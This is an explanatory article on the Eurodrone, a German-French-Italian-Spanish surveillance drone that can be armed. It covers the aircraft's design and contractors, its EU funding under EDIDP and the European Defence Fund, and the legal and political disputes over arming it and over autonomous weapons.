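# EU funding of the Eurodrone under EDIDP and the European Defence Fund

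## What the Eurodrone is and who is building it

The Eurodrone is a large uncrewed aircraft that Germany, France, Italy and Spain are developing together, mainly for surveillance. It has two propeller engines, a wingspan of about 30 metres and attachment points for missiles and guided bombs. Its formal name is the European MALE RPAS (medium-altitude long-endurance remotely piloted aircraft system), and Airbus, which leads the work, now markets it as the U950 Eurodrone. The companies building it finished the detailed design in October 2025 and plan a first flight in 2027. The four governments are paying for nearly all of the programme, and the European Union has added grants towards development.

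### What a MALE drone does

The class takes its name from how high and how long its drones fly. Medium altitude usually means 10,000 to 30,000 feet (roughly 3,000 to 9,000 metres), and long endurance means a day or two without landing. These drones are slow, but they can watch the same road, border or stretch of sea for many hours and send back pictures. Airbus describes this work as persistent observation of vast areas of land and sea, and armed forces call it ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). Many MALE drones also carry weapons, so the crew can strike targets the cameras find.

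"Remotely piloted" means that this crew sits on the ground. The pilot flies the aircraft from a control station, over a direct radio link when it is in line of sight and by satellite when it is further away. According to the German government's written reply to opposition members of parliament, *Serienproduktion der „Eurodrohne“* (Bundestag, 2021), the aircraft has roughly the automation that an autopilot gives a crewed aircraft, plus programmed routines for take-off, landing and keeping the airspace safe if the link drops out for a time. The government wrote that the four nations agreed on the design with the common understanding that the system would not use autonomous procedures.

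### Why four governments wanted their own

European air forces that needed such a drone have mostly bought it abroad. The two obvious choices were the American MQ-9 Reaper, made by General Atomics and flown by France, and the Israeli Heron. OCCAR, the intergovernmental arms organisation that manages the Eurodrone, gives this dependence as the first reason for the project. It writes on its programme page, *MALE RPAS*, that most European surveillance capability relies on manufacturers outside the EU, which weakens Europe's "strategic autonomy".

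The United States controls military exports under its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and a foreign buyer of equipment with American parts on the control list needs US permission to pass it on. Airbus says that the Eurodrone will contain no such parts, so its owners can operate and sell it as they like. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' fact sheet *Eurodrone* lists the same promise among the drone's main features, along with strong protection of sensitive data. An air force that flies a foreign-made drone may worry about who else can see what it records.

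The other reason was industrial. When the four nations ordered the drone in 2022, Airbus (2022) promised more than 7,000 high-technology jobs, and Éric Trappier, the head of the French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, praised the project as an alternative to buying non-European products off the shelf. These manufacturers' arguments don't show that a European drone would be better or cheaper than a Reaper, but they do explain why governments accepted a long development when a finished aircraft was already on sale.

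### Origins

The first push for the Eurodrone came in June 2013, when the firms that are now Airbus Defence and Space and Leonardo joined Dassault in calling on European governments to start a common MALE programme. In 2014 the companies offered to begin with a definition phase. France, Germany and Italy agreed on a study in May 2015. Spain joined later, and in November 2015 the participants handed management to OCCAR.

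The definition study began in September 2016 with a kick-off meeting chaired by OCCAR, Airbus reported at the time. It was meant to combine four countries' requirements into one list and settle what the drone had to do before anyone paid to build it. According to Leonardo's *Eurodrone*, the nations agreed on the basic shape of the aircraft in mid-2017. The companies showed a full-scale model at the Berlin air show in April 2018, and the study ended that year after reviews of the requirements and of an outline design.

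The study reportedly cost €85.79 million, a figure the German members of parliament took from an earlier government answer. By mid-2021, Germany's share was about €26.5 million, of which the government attributed about €4.7 million to the running costs of OCCAR's management. The rest is close to a quarter of the study's total cost, so the four states appear to have split it evenly.

### The aircraft

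Published figures for the Eurodrone differ, largely because Airbus has changed its own. The table compares Airbus' *Dataposter Eurodrone* (2023) with its data sheet *Eurodrone* (2025).

| | 2023 poster | 2025 data sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Wingspan | about 26 m | 30 m |
| Length | about 16 m | 17 m |
| Height | 6 m | 6 m |
| Maximum take-off weight | about 11 t | 13 t class |
| Maximum payload | 2.3 t | 2.3 t |
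| Top speed | about 490 km/h | about 500 km/h |
| Altitude | 45,000 ft | 40,000 ft class |

The 2025 sheet is probably the better guide, since it is newer and more specific. It also names the engines, two Avio Catalyst turboprops (turbines that drive propellers), and gives an endurance of up to 40 hours, depending on the load and the mission. But Airbus' current product page, *A new class of multi-mission RPAS*, still lists the old weight of about 11 tonnes, and it gives the endurance as "up to 40 h" in one passage and more than 30 hours in another. The wingspan is also odd, because Osborne (2021) already gave it as 30 metres two years before the poster. If the 13-tonne figure is right, the aircraft has gained up to two tonnes since 2023 but can carry no more than before.

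The Eurodrone is very large by either weight. Osborne described it as twice the size of the Reaper and expected it to become the largest military turboprop drone yet. "Medium altitude" is now a loose description, because 40,000 feet is well above the usual band for the class. Airbus titles its data sheet "Large Long Endurance RPAS".

The standard equipment includes a daylight and infrared camera from the French company Safran, a surveillance radar from Leonardo and a receiver that identifies ships from their radio signals. Heavier or more specialised loads can hang from five points, one under the body and two under each wing. Germany planned to use these points for two additions solely for its own aircraft, a pod that intercepts radio signals and a system that gathers very precise three-dimensional terrain data. Airbus advertises later roles, including hunting submarines and giving early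 warning of aircraft. India and Japan are observers in the programme, and Airbus has signed a memorandum of understanding to explore a Japanese anti-submarine version.

### Flying among airliners

Much of the Eurodrone's size and complexity comes from the four nations' requirement that it fly in ordinary airspace, alongside airliners. Military drones generally fly in corridors or zones that the authorities close to other traffic (segregated airspace). Airbus argues that using ordinary airspace would save time and fuel, because the drone could take direct routes and would not need emergency landing sites planned in advance.

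To be certified, the Eurodrone has to pass tests much like those for a crewed aircraft. Airbus intends to certify it against STANAG 4671, NATO's airworthiness standard for uncrewed aircraft, and the relevant parts of CS-25, the EU aviation safety agency's rules for large aeroplanes. The second engine helps meet these requirements because the aircraft can return home on one engine if the other fails. Leonardo expects that redundancy to ease restrictions on flights over densely populated parts of Europe. Two engines also supply more electricity for the sensors. The design includes protection against ice and lightning, a collision-avoidance system of the kind airliners carry, and text messaging with air traffic controllers. The pilot, who is on the ground, must be able to talk to controllers at all times, so the data links have to be extremely dependable.

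The hardest item is "detect and avoid", the equipment that takes over a pilot's job of watching for other aircraft and steering clear of them. Airbus now presents a certified system as a feature of the Eurodrone, although the aircraft has not yet flown and certification is still only planned. In 2021, however, the German government said the four nations' agreed requirement was only that the drone be ready for the installation of a weather radar or a detect-and-avoid system.

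The requirement came from Germany, which has crowded skies. Osborne reports that French lawmakers blamed the requirement for an aircraft they called obese and overly complex. The disagreement is partly about where each air force expects to fly. France had used its Reapers mainly over the Sahel, where there are few airliners to avoid, while a drone taking off from a German base encounters them immediately.

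### Who orders it

OCCAR, the Organisation for Joint Armament Co-operation, places the orders on behalf of all four governments. It is an intergovernmental body separate from the EU, though some trade press articles, such as Mönch's *Eurodrone Contract Signed*, wrongly describe it as part of the EU. Germany is the lead nation. Each state has its own officials on the project. In Germany, a section of the military procurement office monitors costs and presents the national position to OCCAR, which chairs the talks among the four states.

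On 24 February 2022 OCCAR signed the main contract with Airbus, worth €7.1 billion according to Tran (2022), in *The Eurodrone Program Moves Ahead*. It covers development, production and the first five years of support. The unit of purchase is the system, which consists of three aircraft and two ground control stations, and the contract is for 20 systems. OCCAR's own count is therefore 60 aircraft and 40 ground stations. Janes (2022), the defence publisher, gave the planned division:

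| Country | Systems | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7 | 21 |
| Italy | 5 | 15 |
| France | 4 | 12 |
| Spain | 4 (option for 2 more) | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 60 |

Some reports give 21 systems or 63 aircraft instead. German opposition members, for example, used the figure of 63 in the introduction to their 2021 questions, but the national figures they listed right after it, 21, 15, 12 and 12, add up to 60. Perhaps somebody mistook Germany's 21 aircraft for 21 systems and multiplied by three. The division among the countries is a plan from 2022. In 2026 France removed the money for its purchases up to 2035 from its defence plans, so the French part is now in doubt.

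### Who builds it

Airbus Defence and Space in Germany is the prime contractor. It signed the contract with OCCAR, is responsible for the whole aircraft and passes parts of the work to three major subcontractors, one in each of the other countries. The work is deliberately divided this way under the principle of "geographic return", by which a country's share of the work is meant to follow its share of the purchases. A government that orders fewer aircraft can therefore expect less work for its companies.

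According to Shephard Media, the German company handles flight management, integration into civil airspace, the ground control station and the final assembly line at Manching in Bavaria. Its Spanish sister company, Airbus Defence and Space S.A.U., builds the tail and the fuselage, which it assembles at Getafe near Madrid before it goes to Germany.

The Italian contractor Leonardo designs and produces the entire wing. It also supplies the electrical and environmental control system, the armament system and the mission system, which consists of the sensors and computers used for surveillance. Airbus keeps the flight and mission electronics separate so that engineers can later change a sensor without recertifying the aircraft's flying qualities.

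Dassault was responsible for flight control and mission communications, according to Hepher, Siebold and Loeve's *Dassault, Airbus in new Eurodrone row after fighter collapse, sources say* (June 2026). Mönch's earlier list of its work also includes communications, along with landing and maintenance systems. Dassault has since been removed from the programme. La Lettre's *Eurodrone*, a French press report from November 2026, says the company is seeking compensation from Airbus through arbitration, while the French armed forces stay in the programme. One passage on Airbus' product page leaves Dassault out of the list of major subcontractors, but another still includes it.

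### Where the EU comes in

The participating states are paying for the Eurodrone aircraft and will own them, while the EU helps pay for development. When the contract was signed, the European Commission's *Eurodrone* (2022) described it as an agreement between Airbus and OCCAR, which acted for those states. The EU has contributed through two schemes. The European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP), a €500 million trial for 2019 and 2020, co-financed the development of defence equipment. Its successor, the European Defence Fund (EDF), supports defence research and development from 2021 to 2027. EDIDP granted the Eurodrone about €98 million in 2021, and the Commission set aside another €100 million under the EDF in 2024. Together, these sums are less than 3 per cent of the value of the 2022 contract.

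## How the EU grants work and what they paid for

The EU's money for the Eurodrone goes towards engineering work and cannot buy aircraft. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1092*, the 2018 law that set up EDIDP, allowed the scheme to support studies, design, prototypes, testing and certification, but not production or procurement. The Commission used EDIDP to help pay for the drone's design up to the preliminary design review (PDR), which checks that an initial design is mature enough for detailed design to begin. It then offered €100 million from the European Defence Fund for the work after that review, but nobody won that money in the 2024 funding round.

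### How the first grant came about

Companies usually compete for EU defence grants. The Commission publishes a call, consortia submit proposals, and independent experts help evaluate them. The Eurodrone consortium instead received a direct award, a grant to a named consortium without a competitive call. The regulation allows this only in "duly justified and exceptional circumstances". Tigner writes in *EU's trial programme for defence capability set to disburse its final funding* that the condition was that the EU had no other competitive consortium.

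The Commission's public justification doesn't quite address that condition. In its project fact sheet, *European Medium Altitude Long Endurance Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (MALE RPAS)* (2021), the Commission states that such drones have become an integral part of defence operations and that no European product could meet the demand. That explains why the EU might want a European drone, but not why only one group of companies could design it. A rival bid was unlikely anyway, because the governments had been working with Airbus, Dassault and Leonardo on the drone's requirements since 2016.

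In November 2020, the Commission signed an agreement that put OCCAR in charge of the grant, which still needed a favourable opinion from a committee of member states and the Commission's final approval. OCCAR would sign the grant agreement with the companies and monitor the work, and the Commission would supervise through reports. The Commission chose OCCAR for its 20 years of experience with joint arms programmes, according to the European Commission's *Contribution agreements signature between the Commission and OCCAR* (2020). OCCAR also already handled the four states' procurement contract, so it could keep their payments in step with the EU's.

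The European Commission announced the award on 30 June 2021, together with a smaller direct award of €37 million for ESSOR, a secure military radio. OCCAR (2021) reported that its director signed the grant agreement in Rome on 15 July with Airbus Defence and Space in Germany, the consortium's coordinator. The Commission later explained that the agreement would take effect only with the start of "Stage 2", meaning the main contract of 24 February 2022.

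The seven-month wait makes sense because an EDIDP consortium had to show that it had other money for whatever the EU did not cover. For the Eurodrone, that money came from the states' contract. Without it, the EU would have been paying for a third of a design phase while nobody had committed to fund the rest.

### What the €98 million covers

The European Commission puts the total cost of the funded phase at €290,087,920.78 and the maximum EU contribution at €98,115,022, over 18 months. In 2020 it had expected the grant to last three years. The shorter period fits the original schedule better, because 18 months from the signing of the contract would have ended in August 2023, and *Eurodrone program bags fresh round of EU subsidies* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024) gives September 2023 as the first planned date for the preliminary design review (PDR), which was later delayed. The beneficiaries were the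 German and Spanish Airbus companies, Dassault and Leonardo. The Commission's fact sheet has no breakdown of the sum by company.

The EU's contribution was capped at €98 million, or 34 per cent of the phase's cost, which left about €192 million for the states' contract to cover. This made the EU a substantial funder of the early design, though its final payment may have been below the cap. The 34 per cent share does not prove that the design would have stalled without the grant.

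The same grant is about 1.4 per cent of the €7.1 billion contract. This is the more useful figure for judging whether EU money could have swayed the four governments deciding whether to buy the drone. It is a poor measure of the EU's contribution to development, because the contract also covers production and support, which EDIDP could not legally fund.

The Eurodrone grant took almost a fifth of EDIDP's €500 million. *Defence industry*, by the consultancy Welcomeurope, repeats the Commission's figures for the final round, in which 26 other projects shared a little over €158 million, or about €6 million each. The Eurodrone received roughly 16 times that average.

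### Funding rates and ownership

EDIDP could pay up to the full eligible cost of a design but at most 20 per cent of the cost of a prototype, which is often the most expensive part of development. Companies could also claim overheads at a flat rate of 25 per cent of their direct costs, excluding subcontracts.

Projects under PESCO (Permanent Structured Cooperation, the EU framework for joint defence projects) could get another 10 percentage points. The Eurodrone is a PESCO project, so EDIDP could have paid 30 per cent of the cost of a prototype. Consortia could get further bonuses if they gave enough of the work to small and mid-sized companies. The bonuses could add no more than 35 points in total, so the highest possible rate for a prototype was 55 per cent.

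Grants could cover up to 100 per cent of design work even without the PESCO bonus, so the Eurodrone's 34 per cent rate was far below the legal maximum. The reason was probably the budget. The Commission had been planning on about €100 million since at least 2020, and paying for the whole phase would have used 58 per cent of EDIDP's funds.

The EU does not own the results of the grant and has no claim on the intellectual property. The companies had to settle those rights among themselves in an internal agreement. In return for the grant, the EU limits foreign control. Beneficiaries had to be established in the EU and, with narrow exceptions, free of control from outside it, and no non-EU country may restrict the use of the results. A company that transfers ownership of the results to a non-EU country must notify the Commission, and must repay the grant if the transfer conflicts with the scheme's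 objectives. These rules do not cover sales of finished aircraft to a country such as Japan, because the regulation leaves arms exports to the member states.

### The second €100 million

In March 2024 the European Commission adopted its annual plan for the European Defence Fund, *Commission Implementing Decision of 15.3.2024* (2024), which budgeted €100 million for a topic on a MALE drone (EDF-2024-DA-C4ISR-MALE). This was a call for proposals that any eligible consortium could answer, although Gosselin-Malo's headline presented the money as already won by the Eurodrone. In practice, the call was for the Eurodrone. A Commission spokesperson told Gosselin-Malo that the Commission did not plan to support another European MALE drone and wanted additional capabilities for "the actual Eurodrone".

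The European Commission's *Call for EDF development actions implemented via actual cost grants* (2024) required applicants to continue the design from the PDR, where the EDIDP grant ended, until the system was ready for testing, then build a prototype and fly it. The drone had to be able to fly surveillance missions of at least 26 hours and land automatically. It also had to be capable of "armed ISTAR", which means surveillance by a drone that can strike what it finds.

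Applicants also had to design and build a common sensor pod, a container that hangs under the aircraft. Countries often keep their equipment for intercepting signals secret even from allies, so the Commission proposed a shared outer shell that each country could fill with its own electronics. This would have suited Germany, which already planned a signals pod for its own aircraft. The pod was not to delay the existing programme.

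The conditions resembled EDIDP's. Welcomeurope's *European Defence Fund*, a summary of the call, lists a minimum of three entities from three EU or associated countries, no control from outside those countries, and a duration of 12 to 48 months. For the prototype, at least two states had to intend to buy the drone or use it together, and they had to agree, or intend to agree, on technical specifications. The Commission had already chosen OCCAR to manage the grant. The Commission asked for a supply chain open to competing firms, rather than "a pre-determined black box".

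Applications closed on 5 November 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.9.2025* (2025), C(2025) 6378, lists 60 winning proposals and 23 on a reserve list. None of the 83 is for the MALE topic, so the €100 million had no recipient in that round. Each of the other 13 topics in the development call had at least one winner.

In May 2025 the European Commission's *Commission mobilises €910 million to boost European defence and close capability gaps* (2025) announced 62 projects, two more than the September decision. The two extra projects are almost certainly medical, because the 2024 work programme provided for two grants to an existing medical consortium without a call, worth €25 million together. Adding them to the €883 million in the decision gives about €908 million of the €910 million announced, which is too little left for a €100 million drone grant. The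 count was still 62 when the Commission began signing agreements, according to its *European Defence Fund* (2025), published that December.

The Commission gave no reason in its decision. It received 28 proposals for the whole development call, according to a notice on DevelopmentAid's *Defence multi-dimensional communication standard* (2024), a page about another topic in the call. Fourteen won and three went on the reserve list, so 11 failed. The Commission does not name them in the decision, and it is unclear whether the Eurodrone companies applied and lost or never applied.

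Timing may have been a difficulty, though this is a guess. The companies finished the detailed design in October 2025, before the Commission announced the first signatures, so much of the design work the call covered was done before a grant could have started. The money does not seem to have gone to the runners-up either. The winning development proposals total about €487 million, some €92 million below the call's budget, yet the Commission left three other proposals on the reserve list for lack of funds.

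### When a partner leaves

In July 2026, Singsit (2026) reported in *Dassault Aviation confirms dispute with Airbus over Eurodrone project* that Dassault's head, Éric Trappier, had accused Airbus of trying to exclude the company. Under EDIDP, a beneficiary's departure, such as Dassault's, carries no automatic penalty. If something happens during the funded work that could make the consortium ineligible, the company concerned must inform the Commission. The Commission then assesses whether the consortium still meets the conditions and what should happen to the funding.

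If Dassault had left while the work was under way, the consortium would probably have needed another partner. It had to include companies from three member states, and three of its members had to be independent of one another. The two Airbus companies and Leonardo would still have covered Germany, Spain and Italy, but on a plain reading of the rule, the Airbus companies would not have counted as independent of each other because they belong to the same group.

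By 2026, the companies had finished both the design work that the grant covered and the detailed design that follows it. The regulation does not require repayment for finished work if a company later leaves the programme, though the grant agreement may be stricter. The rights to Dassault's share of the design depend on the companies' internal agreement.

A government's withdrawal would matter less for eligibility. Only two member states had to agree on common requirements for EDIDP design work, and the 2024 call required only two prospective buyers for the prototype. Germany, Italy and Spain could meet both conditions without France.

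### Would the states have paid anyway?

The main argument for the grants is sovereignty, which is also the first reason OCCAR gives for the drone itself. In the 2024 call, the European Commission added that foreign restrictions on technology transfer prevent European forces from fully adapting the drones they buy.

There is also an argument for funding development at EU level. Development is risky and expensive, and governments that build a weapon together often struggle to agree on what it should do, which causes delays and raises costs. A grant that depends on common requirements gives them a reason to settle their differences early. The European Commission also expected open tenders to bring smaller suppliers into the Eurodrone programme. This could spread the benefit well beyond the grant's four direct recipients, all large manufacturers, but in 2022 those tenders were still to come.

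One objection to the first grant is that the four states would have paid for the design themselves. The EU said the European Defence Fund "would not replace national efforts" and should encourage governments to invest more. The Eurodrone's history gives reason to doubt that the grant led them to invest more. The states had already financed the definition study and agreed on the aircraft's basic shape, and the EU money became available only once they had signed a contract 70 times its size. If they would have paid anyway, the grant did not give Europe a drone that it would otherwise have lacked. It mainly benefited the four national treasuries if the contract price took it into account, with taxpayers in the other 23 member states helping to cover their bill, and the companies if the price did not.

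The condition attached to the grant can also support the opposite view. In November 2020 the Commission was publicly offering up to €100 million while the main contract was still unsigned, so the governments and companies knew what they would lose if they failed to agree. EU money is also no longer marginal in defence research. Defense News' *European Defence Fund funnels money to drones, hypersonic defense, AI* (2025) reports a calculation by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, that the European Defence Fund accounts for around 15 per cent of all EU defence research and development spending. Only France and Germany spend more. But those two countries were also buyers of the Eurodrone, and they were better able than anyone else to finance its design on their own.

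The first grant probably changed who paid for the early design more than whether it went ahead. The best evidence is that the companies completed the detailed design without a second grant of €100 million, which was not awarded. But by then the states had a binding contract, which they did not have when the Commission made the first award. This evidence also does not cover the common sensor pod, which the states may have been less willing to fund.

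## The dispute over EU money for a drone that can be armed

Opponents of the EU grants for the Eurodrone argue that the EU treaties forbid spending the common budget on weapons, that the EU should not help to build a drone that can carry missiles, and that the money is a step towards machines that kill without a human decision. These objections are separate, since a grant can be legal but unwise and a drone can carry missiles without choosing its own targets, but opponents often raise them together. In a 2021 statement, GUE/NGL, the Left group in the European Parliament, listed the Eurodrone beside "AI-supported armaments" as a dangerous new weapons system, then accused the Commission of using a trick to get round the treaty.

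### May the EU budget pay for weapons development?

The legal objection starts from Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which sets out who pays for the EU's common foreign and security policy. The EU budget covers most of the policy's operating costs, but the article excludes "expenditure arising from operations having military or defence implications". Member states normally pay for this in proportion to the size of their economies.

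The Commission answers that its defence funds belong to a different policy. Its 2018 proposal for the European Defence Fund relied on Article 173 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU support the competitiveness of its industry, and on three articles about research. On this reasoning, a grant to Airbus for designing a drone is industrial aid, so Article 41(2) does not apply. The Parliament and the Council kept this legal basis in the final regulation of April 2021. EDIDP, which paid for the Eurodrone's early design, was based on Article 173 alone.

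The most detailed case against this came from Andreas Fischer-Lescano, a law professor in Bremen whom the Left group asked for an expert opinion. Fischer-Lescano (2018), in *Legal Issues Relating to the Establishment of a European Defence Fund (EDF)*, argued that the Fund lacks a legal basis whichever purpose one assigns to it:

- If its main purpose is defence, it belongs under the foreign and security policy, and Article 41(2) keeps it out of the EU budget.
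- If its main purpose is industry and research, the treaty already has special provisions for defence industry and defence research. They give those tasks to the European Defence Agency, an EU body that the member states steer, and a special provision displaces a general one such as Article 173.
- If the purposes are inseparable, the EU cannot combine the two legal bases, because foreign policy decisions need unanimity in the Council and industrial policy needs only a majority.

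The EU's Court of Justice decides such disputes by looking at the aim and content of a law. Much in the Fund looks like defence policy. Fischer-Lescano pointed to its name, to the requirement that research have an "exclusive focus on defence applications", and to the Commission's financial statement, which listed the costs under "Security and Defence". In its fact sheet on the Eurodrone grant, the Commission also gives reasons for the direct award that are almost all about defence and sovereignty. It mentions the benefit to European suppliers in one sentence of the project description.

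Supporters of the Fund can point out that its stated objective is a more competitive, efficient and innovative defence industry, and that the money goes to companies and research bodies. The Commission was always open about the military side. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *The European Commission*, Elżbieta Bieńkowska, then the commissioner for industry, promoted the Fund as good for both strategic autonomy and the industry's competitiveness. A recital in the Council of the EU's text of the regulation also pairs stronger defence capabilities with a competitive industry. A court would have to decide which of the two is the main aim.

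Much of the argument about Article 41(2) is about the meaning of "operations". On the narrow reading, it means missions, such as sending troops or ships abroad, which would not include designing an aircraft. Fischer-Lescano replied that "implications" requires only a loose connection with defence. He also cited the treaty protocol on Denmark, which kept that country out of EU decisions with "defence implications" and listed the Defence Agency's tasks among them. The treaty's drafters therefore seem to have thought that work on arms research and industry had such implications. The German text, which is as binding as the English, fits his reading better because it has *Maßnahmen* ("measures") instead of "operations".

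Even on the broad reading, Article 41(2) does not by itself make the Fund unlawful. It governs spending under the foreign and security policy, so opponents must first show that the Fund belongs there. The special provisions on the Defence Agency are therefore more important than the financing ban that campaigners usually quote. The treaty gives the Agency the task of helping to strengthen the defence industry, but it does not expressly forbid the EU from doing so by other means. Research is more complicated because another article places all EU research activity under the ordinary research rules. Fischer-Lescano reported that scholars regarded this conflict as unresolved, but argued that it could not justify measures based on Article 173, such as testing and certifying products. His argument bears on the Eurodrone because its grant was for development under that article.

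A Left member of the European Parliament and a campaigner made the same complaint about EDIDP in 2017, before its adoption. *A European Defence Budget in a Legal Vacuum*, published by EurActiv, argued that the scheme's industrial title covered a mainly military purpose. The unease extends beyond the left. Finabel (2026), a body that promotes cooperation between European armies, describes a "structural paradox" in which the EU wants to be a credible defence actor while its treaties restrict what it can pay for. It counts the Fund among the mechanisms that stretch the EU's legal boundaries, along with the European Peace Facility, which the member states finance outside the EU budget and have used to pay for arms for Ukraine.

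### Why no court has settled it

A member state, the Parliament or the Council could have asked the Court of Justice to annul the Fund's regulation without showing that it harmed them. None is known to have done so, which is unsurprising because the governments and the Parliament had just agreed to it. The two-month deadline for a direct challenge passed in 2021.

In Germany, the Left party tried to make the Bundestag bring the case. Its motion, *Antrag zur Erhebung einer Subsidiaritätsklage gemäß Artikel 23 Absatz 1a des Grundgesetzes* (Hunko, Hänsel et al., 2021), called for a subsidiarity action, a lawsuit in which a national parliament challenges an EU law for overstepping the EU's powers. The Bundestag must sue if a quarter of its members request it. The Left held far less than a quarter of the seats, and on 10 June 2021 it failed to find enough support.

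The next day the party went to the German Constitutional Court. Its application, Fischer-Lescano's *Organstreitverfahren* (2021), accused the German government of breaching the constitution by voting for the Fund, and the Bundestag of breaching it by refusing to sue. It could not challenge the EU regulation directly, because the court reviews the acts of German authorities. The case was still pending two years later. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (2023), the Left abstained while every other party on the legal affairs committee, including the Greens, voted that parliament should submit a statement and appoint a lawyer.

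The European Parliament has since gone to court over a different defence scheme, SAFE, which lends governments money to buy arms. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The European Parliament’s challenge to SAFE* explains that the dispute is over whether the EU should have used Article 122, an emergency power, when the scheme's objectives resemble those of Article 173. The Parliament had no vote under Article 122, and it objected to being bypassed, not to defence spending itself.

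A German ruling against the Fund would not automatically affect the Eurodrone's first grant, which came from EDIDP. Opponents would need a separate case against the older regulation, although many of the arguments about Article 173 would be the same.

### A surveillance drone with an armament system

Whether the EU should pay for this drone is a political question, and the Commission's description of the aircraft makes that question look easier than it is. In its fact sheet, the Commission calls the drone "indispensable" for conflict prevention and crisis management, above all for surveillance and reconnaissance. The fact sheet does not mention weapons; the closest it comes is "target acquisition", which means locating things that someone may then attack.

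The design goes further than that description because it includes Leonardo's armament system. Each country decides which weapons, if any, to buy for its own aircraft. Among the buyers, France has flown armed Reapers since 2019 and Italy set aside money in 2021 to arm its own, while Germany had no armed drones when the programme's contract went to parliament.

The EU helped to pay for the design of the whole aircraft up to the preliminary design review, and the published description of that work does not exclude the armament system. In defence of the Commission's description, surveillance is the drone's main job and the grant bought no missiles. But the surveillance design is hard to separate from the strike design, because the same airframe, cameras and data links serve both. Leaving weapons out of the description was not a way round the law, since they were eligible under EDIDP. By 2024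 the Commission was openly asking for an armed drone in its call for the second grant.

Opponents argue that armed drones make force easier to use, because a government can attack without risking a pilot. They also fear that European governments will copy the American practice of killing suspects far from any battlefield. Supporters reply that a drone crew that has watched a place for hours knows more about it than a fast-jet pilot who has just arrived, and that a drone overhead can protect soldiers under attack immediately. Both arguments have merit, and which effect is larger depends mostly on the rules governments set for using the drones. The EU does not set those rules, so when it pays for the design, it helps create a drone whose use it cannot control. That is a reasonable ground for objecting, even for someone who trusts the four current buyers.

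### Germany's argument over arming drones

German politics on armed drones shifted a long way while engineers were still designing the Eurodrone. The German air force already leased the Heron TP, an Israeli drone that can carry missiles, but flew it unarmed. The coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had agreed to decide on weapons only after a thorough legal and ethical debate. In December 2020 the Social Democrats refused to approve them, saying the debate had not gone far enough. Norbert Walter-Borjans, then the party's co-leader, warned that the line between protecting soldiers and killing by joystick was extremely thin. Fritz Felgentreu, the party's defence spokesman, had supported arming the drones and resigned from that post in protest.

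Four months later, on 14 April 2021, the Social Democrats on the budget committee voted for the Eurodrone. The conditions that opposition members described in their questions to the government were about money, and none would have removed the armament system. The committee wanted a say if the contract tied the drone's price to other arms projects, and wanted the armed forces to set up a project organisation to monitor costs.

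The two votes were compatible because the Eurodrone vote left the question of weapons open. In its June 2021 reply to the Bundestag, the government wrote that it planned no combat missions for the Eurodrone because parliament had not yet decided whether to arm drones. But the opposition members had noticed that the defence ministry's website listed fast and highly precise close air support as a third purpose, after two kinds of reconnaissance. Close air support means attacking enemies near friendly troops. The ministry was evidently planning for a drone it could arm later, while the Social Democrats could say they had approved an unarmed one.

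The Social Democrats changed position after the 2021 election. Their coalition agreement with the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats promised to allow armed drones under binding rules, and rejected extrajudicial killings and lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the budget committee approved 140 missiles for the Israeli Heron TP for about €150 million. The purchase did not include weapons for the Eurodrone, but it removed the main political obstacle to arming it, because the 2020 objection was to armed drones in general and had little to do with the Heron TP.

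The Greens also shifted their position, from only narrowly rejecting a complete ban on armed drones at their party conference in June 2021 to agreeing to them in government within six months. Green members of the European Parliament had concentrated instead on the Parliament's weak control over which projects the Fund supports. The Left opposed the Eurodrone, the arming of German drones and the EU's defence funds. Its members of the European Parliament attached a minority opinion to the industry committee's report on the Fund, *Bericht über den Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments* (2018).

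The European Network Against Arms Trade, an alliance of peace groups, objects to any EU subsidy for arms companies. It argues that the money goes to already profitable firms, feeds an arms race and promotes exports. The Eurodrone lends some support to the last point, since Airbus markets the drone as free from American export controls.

The Parliament's majority supported the funding while opposing autonomous weapons. It approved EDIDP in July 2018 by 478 votes to 179. That September it voted 566 to 47 to call for an international ban on weapons that attack without meaningful human control. In April 2019 it approved the deal on the Fund by a much narrower margin, 328 to 231, but the deal now excluded such weapons.

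### Is the Eurodrone an autonomous weapon?

That exclusion is in Article 10(6) of Regulation (EU) 2021/697, which set up the European Defence Fund. It bars the Fund from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. "Engagement" here means attacking a target. The Fund may still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

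The exclusion is fairly narrow. A weapon that operates without human control but destroys only vehicles or radars might fall outside it, because the clause covers strikes against people. A weapon with both a human-controlled mode and an autonomous one might also qualify for funding, since human control would be possible. The regulation does not define "meaningful" human control, so lawyers could argue about whether an operator has it with only two seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer.

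The Eurodrone does not come close to these difficult cases, at least in the design that the German government has described publicly. The government told the Bundestag in 2021 that, even if Germany later armed the drone, the system was not designed to carry out combat missions without the crew's active involvement. A person would still choose the target and fire. The drone's autopilot-like routines only help to fly the aircraft, which Article 10(6) does not cover.

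Article 10(6) did not apply to the Eurodrone's first grant, which came from EDIDP. EDIDP's operative rules did not specifically exclude autonomous weapons, and ruled out only products that international law prohibits. International law restricts how armed forces may use drones, but it does not ban remotely piloted armed drones, and in 2021 no treaty banned autonomous weapons. Article 10(6) is stricter, and would have applied to the second €100 million if anyone had won it.

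### The classified answers on AI

In 2024 the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, asked the German government whether the Eurodrone's developers were considering artificial intelligence for controlling the drone and for combat. They also asked whether the Eurodrone could direct hundreds of small drones as a swarm and so attack several targets at once. The government's public reply of June 2024, *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Projekt EURODROHNE*, contains neither answer. The government classified both at Germany's lowest level of secrecy and left them at the Bundestag for authorised readers.

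The Bundesregierung said that open answers would reveal commercially sensitive technical details and allow conclusions about Germany's future military capabilities. It gave the same reasons for withholding answers on whether the Eurodrone could patrol the sea and work with the navy's P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft. Airbus openly advertises maritime roles for the drone, so secrecy alone does not suggest an alarming answer, and the classification is not evidence for or against autonomous attack. Even a "yes" on AI could mean software that sorts camera images or suggests a route.

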